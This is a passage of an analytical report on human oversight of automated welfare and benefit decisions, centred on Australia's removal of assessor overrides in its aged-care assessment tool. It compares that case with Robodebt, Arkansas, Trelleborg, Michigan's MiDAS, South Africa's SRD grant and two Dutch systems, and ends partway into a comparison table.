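Much of the research on over-reliance focuses on the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish scheme, argues that this leaves out the conditions in which caseworkers work. It identifies four kinds of influence on how they oversee the algorithm: the policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

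Time is probably the simplest of these conditions to change. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can both make people rely more on a tool.

The rules can also make it harder to override a recommendation than to approve it. Suppose an approval takes 10 minutes and an override takes 40, because an override needs a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. In that extra half hour, the caseworker could have dealt with three more families. If her manager counts the files she closes, she will look less productive whenever she catches a mistake. She may also worry that the supervisor will refuse to sign. Even if she doesn't trust the software at all, she could come to accept nearly everything it recommends, as many of the Polish clerks seem to have done.

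Allegheny also required a supervisor's approval to override the tool, and its screeners still rejected about a third of the mandatory labels. So this requirement doesn't always make staff defer to the algorithm, at least where they have time and good information. It also has a legitimate purpose, because an agency needs some protection against careless or prejudiced overrides.

Staff may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an algorithm. Green cites research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. A caseworker who once assessed 30 families a week and now reads 30 scores gets little practice at judging how poor a family is, and new colleagues may never learn. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, finds that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities, so an agency may not notice that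 a skill has gone. Loss of skill is the cause that best fits a gradual slide into full automation, because it gets worse as experienced staff leave. It would also make the slide hard to reverse, since an agency cannot restore a skill just by changing its rules.

Language models may also weaken review by replacing the evidence a reviewer would use to catch a mistake. The Parliament Magazine article points out that millions of people have easily spotted errors in the output of chatbots such as ChatGPT, but people find it easiest to spot errors about things they already know. A caseworker who reads only a model's summary of a 60-page file may have no way to tell that the summary omits an eviction notice. The Allegheny screeners could catch wrong scores because they still looked at the records behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that even displaying the data behind each score might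 have discouraged the screeners from checking those records, although it might equally have helped them discover the fault.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose software at Samira's NGO assesses 1,000 families and gets 100 of them wrong. The caseworkers override 20 results, fixing ten errors and adding ten new ones. The other 90 errors remain, so the total is still 100.

The caseworkers did have some insight into which files contained errors. They found ten errors in the 20 files they picked, while a random selection of 20 would have contained about two.

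A simple count treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If the ten correct overrides restored food to hungry families, and the ten mistaken ones gave food to families who could have managed without it, the review was probably worthwhile. If the caseworkers instead stopped ten payments correctly and cut off ten hungry families by mistake, the NGO would have done better to keep the software's results.

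The override rate in this example is 2 percent, and very different offices could report the same figure:

| Office, with 1,000 files each | Software's errors | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samira's NGO | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Accurate software, careful staff | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, deferential staff | 300 | 20 | 0 | 280 |

An agency can plant errors to test whether an office's staff review recommendations carefully or mostly accept them. It could take 50 old files whose right answers it has established, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the normal caseload, making sure that no real family is affected. If the staff correct 45 of them, they are reviewing carefully. If they correct five, they are mostly accepting what they see. The result is approximate with only 50 files, and five corrections would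 be consistent with a true detection rate of about 3 to 22 percent. The agency should also count mistaken overrides on files where the recommendation was right, because someone who rejected every recommendation would catch all the planted errors.

This method tests only for mistakes that a reviewer could find in the file. It can't show whether staff would notice that a family had sold its furniture to pay for medicine if nobody had recorded it. The planted errors also need to resemble the software's real ones, because an obvious error, such as a two-year-old listed as the family's wage earner, would be too easy to catch.

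Another method is a blind second assessment, in which a second officer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation. Suppose these officers decide differently from the software in 15 percent of cases, while the ordinary reviewers, who see its recommendation, override it in only 2 percent. If the two groups are otherwise similar, seeing the recommendation has a large effect on the reviewers' decisions.

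That effect might still be good. If two officers working blind also disagree with each other in 12 percent of cases, much of the 15 percent may be ordinary inconsistency between people, which the software could be helping to reduce. The agency could find out who was right by visiting the families whose cases are in dispute, which would mean 30 visits in a sample of 200 cases. It should also visit some families on whom everyone agreed, because the officer and the software may have relied on the same outdated record.

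## Australia's home-care algorithm: how the power to override was removed

Override rates and planted errors are useful only while staff are allowed to disagree with the software. Australia's home-care system, where assessors lost that permission on 1 November 2025, is the closest match to the drift to full automation that critics fear. An algorithm now sets the level of ongoing help an older person can get at home, and the assessor who interviewed the person can't change it.

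The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors complete with the older person. A separate algorithm in the tool decides how urgent the case is. The results feed into Support at Home, which began on the day the override ended. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaigner writes that their partner, who has a brain tumour, went from the third of four levels under the old system to the third of eight under the new one, so the couple expect to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking.

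### From trial to rule

In February 2021 a royal commission recommended that Australia replace its separate aged-care assessment programmes with a single process. The health department had begun building prototypes of the IAT in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that an official told a Senate inquiry these assessors could override the result.

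A much larger trial began in April 2023, and over three months assessors completed 22,002 assessments of older Australians. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether the trial's data were good enough to build a classification system. Its review is among the papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. Taylor Fry's opinion mainly concerned a system that would work alongside human funding assessments, and it called the possibility that a person would still make the final decision "an important consideration". The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

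Taylor Fry expected the department to test the model substantially before using it, and to consider the results when deciding how much responsibility to leave with a person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding.

The trial collected data on fewer people for some tests than for the questionnaire as a whole. Assessors used these tests only when a person met certain criteria, and fewer than 3 percent of people, or at most about 660, took the depression test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria. That explanation is less convincing for the memory and thinking tests, which assessors rarely used in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

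The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that in May 2025 the official guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results. The guide encouraged them to consider the person's goals and add their own recommendations. Five months later, officials were exchanging emails about what the new guidance on overrides should say. The department published the guidance on 31 October, the day before the new programme began. Assessors who recommended ongoing home support now had to accept the level the tool produced.

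In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said this had "clarified" when assessors could override the tool. Officials put it more bluntly in a list of questions they prepared for the same calls. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and was about how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the outcome right. The suggested answer cited the 22,000 assessments, which Taylor Fry had reviewed for a different purpose.

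The legal basis is rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. The department says the rule leaves no room to recommend a different level. In *Senate Speech*, Paul Scarr (2026), who sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, objected that the rule does not mention overrides. He said nothing put before the committee had suggested that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule that defines who belongs at level 3 can prevent an assessor from choosing level 4 without using the word "override", and a committee could easily miss that.

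### What assessors still do

An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The assessor asks the questions, chooses which of 11 clinically validated tests to use, and enters the answers. About 24 percent of assessments happen over the phone. An assessment delegate, who is the legal decision-maker, issues the approval, and the assessor writes a support plan that explains what services the person can use.

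Assessors can still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care or a programme to restore someone's abilities, or to recommend residential care for someone who will not also get ongoing home support. They can't raise someone from level 3 to level 4. In its prepared answers, the department also ruled out overrides for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to use culturally appropriate tests. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision if somebody has entered a wrong answer.

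The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who pressed it would be asked for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and follow up with organisations whose assessors broke the guidance, and promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. A change in the rules therefore removed the power to override, with little or no change to the software.

The algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second how well their needs are already being met, and the third "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. The published rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations used in the third. The department says none of this is artificial intelligence. That may be right, but it doesn't change what an assessor can do about the result.

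Assessors can type notes, but the notes have no effect on the level. The algorithm uses only categories and numbers, so a failing marriage or an unsafe staircase can affect the result only if one of the set questions covers it. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the senators that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical", but that the notes helped assessors write the support plan. The trial versions had the same boxes for notes, and assessors said they valued them. In the 2022 trial, however, assessors who noted something the questions had missed could override the result.

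David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for if they couldn't change anything. Atkinson replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool as trained. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. In her account, the assessor decides "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that it accurately represents the person.

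An assessor still has to judge whether a woman who says she manages in the shower really does, and a wrong answer can produce the wrong level of help. But confirming the answers is different from deciding how much help they justify. Suppose an assessor visits a man of 86 and correctly records that he can cook, wash and dress. She also learns that he has left the gas on twice this month and that the daughter who looks in on him is about to move abroad. If no set question captures those facts, she can truthfully confirm the answers while believing that the level is far too low. She can correct errors in the record but cannot change how the algorithm weighs it. The aid decision is how much help to give, and at that stage the rules have formally automated it, even though a person signs it.

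Removing the override may also encourage assessors to adjust the answers they enter when they think the algorithm's result is wrong. Some Polish job-centre clerks did something similar, choosing interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted. Nobody has published evidence that Australian assessors do this. If they do, it would be harder to monitor than an override with a written reason.

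### The government's case

Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the inquiry that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, around 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages were approved at level four, the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60 percent were. Pugh added that some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to the $4 billion in unspent funds built up in the old programme.

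The regional figures are the better evidence, because differences in frailty between regions seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The unspent money is more ambiguous, since people may be unable to find a care worker to spend it on.

The government's other argument is cost. Funding for aged care is limited, so if assessors raise many people's levels, others may wait longer or the government may have to find more money. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said that a bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits by around five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) called these claims unsubstantiated. Some increase in cost and waiting times is still plausible, because the bill would let assessors correct results only when the tool had underestimated someone's needs.

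These arguments support giving every assessor a common starting point, which the tool could do with or without an override. The figures from the old system cover assessors who had wide discretion from the start, so they don't show how often the same assessors would depart from a recommended level, or whether those in one state would do so much more than those in another. The department was well placed to find out, since assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. It could have published the overrides by region and required a second signature where they looked excessive. At the hearing, its officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

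The new system is also less consistent than the argument implies. People who already had a package moved to the new programme without being reassessed. Atkinson said reassessing them would not have been practical. Two people with the same needs can therefore get different amounts because one applied a year earlier. This inconsistency should shrink as people are reassessed or leave the programme.

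The change also did not save much on assessors. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), records that the department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments in December 2024. Unlike the cost-cutting managers in the slippery slope argument, Australia kept paying assessors and removed only their authority over the result.

### Why the review figures give no error rate

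People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Pugh told the senators that the department had registered about 800 requests for review since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them, 24 of which ended in a different decision.

Neither 24 out of 181 (13 percent) nor 24 out of 800 (3 percent) is a reliable error rate, because more than 600 cases were still open and the first to finish may have been the simplest or the weakest. Aged Care Guide reported later figures before the Senate voted on the override bill. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, which means they changed 59 percent of the 224 they decided. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

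That isn't an error rate either, because people with a surprising result are more likely to ask for a review. Many others never ask, because they are ill or don't know they can. Suppose 100,000 people have been assessed. If one in ten people with a wrong result asks for a review and wins, 132 changed decisions imply 1,320 wrong results, or about 1.3 percent. If one in a hundred does, they imply 13,200, or about 13 percent. People who got too much help have no reason to complain, so their cases would hardly appear.

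The reviewers may also have to apply the same rule as the delegates. In July the minister proposed giving the head of the department discretion over contested cases, which suggests that the department's reviewers lacked that discretion. If so, they could change a level when an answer was wrong or somebody had misapplied the process, but would have to uphold an unsuitable level if it followed correctly from accurate answers. The 92 affirmed cases would then include those that critics worry about most.

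Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts used people's answers to score how much support those people would need, and that no studies have tested how well these integrated assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. It argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound. They may, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so we can't judge whether the final level is reliable from the number of tests alone. The article also raises a more serious concern, that the algorithm may systematically give people less support than experts would. Blind second assessments of a random sample would be a fairly easy way to check this.

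### The political response

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight. The government began a "rapid review" in June. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) found that the review covered how the tool set priorities but not human oversight.

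On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill's main changes would let assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain more, and allow a backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. The Greens' statement on the vote, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), said the algorithm was "consistently underassessing" people. The main public evidence was a large number of complaints. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers have a financial interest in people being assessed at higher levels, and 150 cases out of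 many thousands can't show that the tool is consistently wrong, though they can show that some people needed a remedy they didn't have.

By then the government had introduced a carve-out for people with motor neurone disease and a temporary arrangement for double assessments, and it let delegates send a questionnaire back to the assessor if they spotted errors. Anne Ruston, the opposition senator who introduced the bill, argued that these exceptions settled the matter: "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a tool can work for most people and fail badly for a few, which is the usual reason for allowing an override. A carve-out helps only people with a condition that officials have already recognised as a problem, while an assessor might notice problems that officials have not yet recognised.

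Just before the vote, Rae promised that the government would let delegates refer contested cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to affect only a "small number of people". Ruston urged the government to let the House of Representatives vote on the Senate's bill instead. The bill has not become law, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it in the House.

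The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers lead to results. It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover welfare debts. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

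The department had anticipated the first of these problems. In an email of 19 October 2025 about the recommendation on transparency, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but acknowledged that the rules left out the equations in the third layer. A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The two were describing different things, since regression equations are easy to inspect but families and outside experts didn't have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce a result.

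There was a similar argument over testing. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, an opposition statement, says officials confirmed that the algorithm in use had no live trial before it began making decisions. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Both claims can be true because, according to the Ombudsman, those trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Australia had tested the questions at length, but the combination of a revised algorithm and no power to override it was new when it took effect in November 2025.

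The Ombudsman criticised how the department ran the system, but didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, it blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care and called for immediate legislation to let assessors override it. Some of the delay has another cause. The audit office found that in October 2025, before the override ended, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days. The algorithm runs at the end of an assessment, so it can't have caused the wait for one, though a low priority score could lengthen the wait for care afterwards.

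The remaining disagreement is about who should be able to change a result, and how often.

| Proposal | Who could change a result | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has understated needs or priority | Passed by the Senate, not law |
| Ombudsman | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department has "noted" it |
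| Government | The head of the department | Exceptional circumstances, after a delegate escalates the case | Expected in January 2027 |

The government's route would protect consistency best, because a small central team can apply one standard. It depends on delegates escalating cases and on the team keeping up with them. If delegates escalated 1 percent of 200,000 assessments a year, the team would have 2,000 cases. At the time of the hearing, the department had finalised fewer than a quarter of its 800 review requests. Even if the new route opens on time, assessors will have gone fourteen months with no way to get an exception for most people. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

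### Was this function creep?

Officials told the senators that the government had decided to end the override. This expanded the tool's authority but didn't change its use. It wasn't function creep if that term covers only changes made without a fresh decision.

It is less clear when the government decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic dates the decision to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, but Pugh gave that date when asked about the decision to use an algorithm. When asked about the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government". If both decisions date from that budget, the May 2025 guide said assessors could adjust results about a year after ministers had decided to stop them. The petition, citing released emails, says the department warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the tool. That is a campaigner's reading,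 but it would fit with officials still working on the guidance in late October.

Whichever date is right, hardly anyone outside the government could object in time. Aged Care Guide reports that the government did not consult providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The case therefore comes closer to function creep on Koops's criterion of imperceptibility. Assessors noticed at once, but they learned of the change the day before it took effect, from a revised manual that presented it as a clarification. It seems most accurate to call this a deliberate decision that the government disclosed badly. Describing it as drift would make it harder for critics to hold ministers responsible.

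The case also only partly supports the slippery slope argument. The tool began as advice, and nothing stopped the government from making it binding. But there is no evidence of the stages in between, in which human review decays and managers remove it as pointless. Officials gave the opposite reason for removing it, that human discretion made too much difference. And if ministers had settled on a binding algorithm by the 2024–25 budget, the advisory period was a transition to a planned system and did little to cause it. Other agencies should therefore worry less about staff complacency and more about whether a minister or director can end staff's authority to override the tool with a new rule and a revised manual.

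### The disability scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is planning a similar change. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of support needs. It also reports that many people fear "robo-planning". The agency that runs the scheme says people will approve every plan.

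That assurance would also be true of home care, where a delegate approves every classification but can't change the level. It matters more whether the person who approves a disability budget may set a different one, and on what grounds. If the approver can add money for a need the assessment missed, the tool is decision support. If the approver can only check the assessment for accuracy and send it back if it is wrong, disabled people will be in the same position as the man who left the gas on.

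## Other public benefit systems: which automated and which stopped

Arkansas took the same power away from its home-care assessors almost ten years before Australia did. In Australia, there was no sign that review had weakened first. Seven other systems in five countries help show whether that was unusual. Some automated in stages and some all at once, and two ended while people still made the final decisions.

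### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person got, up to 48 a week in a programme for older people and 56 in one for younger people. In 2016 the state merged the two programmes and replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The algorithm grouped people by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. The newspaper's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that most people could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, though those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe, could get more.

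A group of disabled people sued, alleging in the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. A cut of that size would take someone from the old maximum of 56 hours to about 32. The average probably overstates the typical loss, because people with large cuts are the most likely to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said about half of recipients had lost hours, according to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*.

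These cuts suggest that the nurses' judgement had strongly affected awards. If the nurses had already been awarding roughly what the algorithm did, replacing them would have changed little. De Liban says the state wanted to save money. His is an opponent's account, but it fits the cuts better than the idea that the nurses had become redundant.

The Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the people who had sued. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, went further and barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it. He objected that the state had given the public inadequate notice, not that the algorithm measured needs badly. The department got an emergency rule approved that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the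 department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2. According to the newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*, the majority held that the emergency rule was exactly what Griffen had asked for.

The dispute also hurt people who were waiting for care. The department said that Griffen's orders and federal guidance together left it with no way to enrol anyone. At one point it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for an annual assessment. Two years after the nurses lost their discretion, the department apparently could no longer easily go back to relying on their judgement.

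After the litigation ended its use of the first algorithm, Arkansas adopted a less complex one to decide who received care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by people who fought the cuts, reports that the new system classified 30 percent of those on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

### Trelleborg's gradual automation

The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg automated more gradually. *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, a case study by Ranerup and Henriksen, traces the change to 2010, when the municipality began reorganising social assistance, the payments for people who can't support themselves. It opened a help desk in 2014, was taking applications online by September 2015, and introduced automated decisions in 2016. The idea of automating decisions came from simpler services, such as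 security alarms for older people. By the spring of 2017, software was deciding a growing number of claims.

By August 2017 the software handled about 70 percent of applications, with some help from caseworkers. It made the decision itself in 41 percent of those, or about 29 percent of all applications. Caseworkers dealt with rejections. This is sensible because a wrong automatic rejection can leave a family with no money, which is worse than the municipality losing some money on a wrong automatic approval.

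Internal documents anticipated that the software would decide more cases on its own. Three years later it handled around one in three repeat applications, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare management* (2020). One figure counts all applications and the other only repeat ones, but they give no sign of a rapid increase in automation. First-time applicants still met a caseworker, and the software passed an application to a person if the applicant's circumstances had changed significantly. The safeguard on rejections is less certain, because AlgorithmWatch describes rules that could lead to either approval or rejection.

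Trelleborg's best-known result is a fall in handling times from ten days to one, a claim by the municipality that the OECD repeats. But Ranerup and Henriksen cite a municipal report that 97 percent of applicants were already getting a decision within a day in 2015, before Trelleborg automated any decisions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from simpler procedures and online forms, which a municipality can adopt while its caseworkers keep making the decisions.

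Automation reduced the need for staff. The Eticas Foundation reports that Trelleborg cut its caseworkers from 11 to three, and that the number of people receiving benefits fell substantially. The municipality credits its focus on getting people into work, but some people may also have been wrongly refused or put off applying. The smaller caseload alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Trelleborg automated decisions despite widespread doubts that this was legal. According to AlgorithmWatch, everyone who had assessed the question, except the municipality and its lawyers, thought that Swedish municipalities could not legally delegate decisions to software. The reorganisation began under a Conservative majority. The Social Democrats continued it when they took over after the 2014 election, and they were in charge when automated decisions began in 2016. In July 2022 parliament changed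 the law to let municipalities automate decisions.

Staff resisted automation more successfully in the town of Kungsbacka. When it adopted the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. They doubted that the automated part was legal, and feared that focusing on getting people into jobs would mean overlooking concerns such as a child's welfare. By early 2020, Kungsbacka had lost most of its experienced staff and had not introduced full automation.

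### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most human checks within about a year. Centrelink, which pays the country's benefits, had compared the income people declared with their tax records since 1991, but before Robodebt a mismatch only started an inquiry. According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a compliance officer then asked the person for payslips and, if those didn't settle the matter, generally got fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a person's annual income evenly across the year only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year.

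The online system that began in July 2016 sent about 20,000 letters a week. People now had to find their own payslips, some more than five years old. If they didn't, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. The department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, which would have taken its officers 39 years at the old pace.

Averaging goes wrong whenever someone's income varies. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaged over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, her pay is A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and bill her for the supposed overpayment.

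In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, published its findings. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints part of them, including the department's own count from January 2017, when 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The department had good reason to expect this, because only about 40 percent of people had made contact during its pilots in 2015. It launched the system nationally without properly evaluating those pilots, and deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters.

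*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) reports that the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said "There should have been a human in the loop," which is only partly right, because a clerk who averages a year's pay gets the same wrong answer as a computer. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. The old process had protected people by requiring officers to look for the real figures.

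Ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a false description. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department that was preparing the proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman's investigation concluded that the system was lawful. The department resumed the scheme, which it had paused, and continued it until late 2019, when the government's senior lawyer advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

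By then the scheme had produced more than 470,000 incorrect debts, according to *Services Australia's Single Touch Payroll Program*. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through this scheme. Murray and colleagues put the eventual cost at A$565 million.

The government largely dispensed with compliance officers because their work was too slow and expensive for the savings it wanted. Until then, the officers were still asking for payslips and had not drifted into treating every mismatch as a debt. A critic could still argue that the slope began with data-matching in 1991. Without it, the department wouldn't have had hundreds of thousands of old mismatches to turn into debts, just as the voters in Volokh's example wouldn't have approved face recognition if the city had not already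 bought the cameras.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, decided fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, "without human backup", as Government Technology puts it. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS was designed to operate without human oversight, so there was no advisory period during which staff could become complacent.

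The state later reviewed some of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people. It then reviewed about 28,000 other findings in which a person had played some part. It overturned 6,872 (47.5 percent) of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). When it finished in August 2017, the agency put the error rates at 85 percent for decisions the computer had made alone and 44 percent for those involving a person.

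The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff were involved. Their involvement may not explain the whole difference, since they may have handled different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, the process wrongly accused people of fraud almost half the time, which is a very poor record. In 72 percent of the overturned cases in the 2017 sample, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a three-month period, much as Australia did over a year. The staff involved in those cases had evidently not corrected for this.

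Not every reversal proves that the person was innocent. After federal officials disallowed averaging, the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer could supply week-by-week figures, and employers often didn't. Some people may have broken the rules in weeks that nobody could reconstruct. The lack of weekly figures was still a good reason to reverse those findings, because an agency that accuses someone of fraud should have evidence.

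Michigan's agency also stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and only trained staff have made them since. It later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

Software has decided applications for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant from the start. The government launched the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for people with no income or other grant. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases for evidence of income. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and made the automated result final in many cases, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley.

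The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the updated digital process. But the regulations also set a very low income limit, which would have excluded people however the government checked their income. About 8 million people now receive the grant.

The checks can easily count other money as income. Suppose a woman's cousins send her R700 towards a family funeral. That is more than the monthly income limit of R624, so the software refuses her the grant. When she appeals, the system checks the same account again and finds the same R700. The groups that challenged the regulations told the court that the database checks wrongly excluded 33 percent of people and that 99 percent of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These figures come from one side of the case.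 The rejection rate for appeals can't show that the original decisions were right, because an appeal that repeats the same check will nearly always give the same answer.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications and the automated checks. Judge Leonard Twala said the design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people, according to *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026). If so, better software would not have helped much, because exclusion was one of the government's aims.

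The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it argued that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether an online system was fair to people without phones (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Three months later, the court had still not given its judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Someone wrongly refused under the 2022 regulations has now waited more than four years for the courts to settle whether those rules were lawful.

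### Two Dutch systems that ended

Both Dutch systems ended while they were still decision support. SyRI combined records from several government agencies to pick out people in particular neighbourhoods who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Its "risk reports" flagged people for investigation but did not stop anyone's payments. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down SyRI's legislation for violating the right to private life. The court found the legislation too opaque to check how the system selected people. It left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, but held that a report had a significant effect on the person it named. The government did not appeal.

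Amsterdam ended its own system, Smart Check, without a court order. The city wanted the model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation and to treat people more fairly than its caseworkers did. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw found that the city had consulted experts, tested the model for bias and avoided using gender or nationality as inputs. An early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data to correct this.

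In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on consultants.

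Australia's department also ran pilots before it launched Robodebt, and their results were worrying too. Unlike the department, Amsterdam compared its model with the caseworkers and was prepared to accept the result. It may have helped that the city had promised fairness, which the pilot could disprove, whereas Robodebt's managers had promised savings that were already in the national budget.

### Comparing the systems

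| System | People's role before | People's role afterwards | Who changed it | Reported effect | Outcome |
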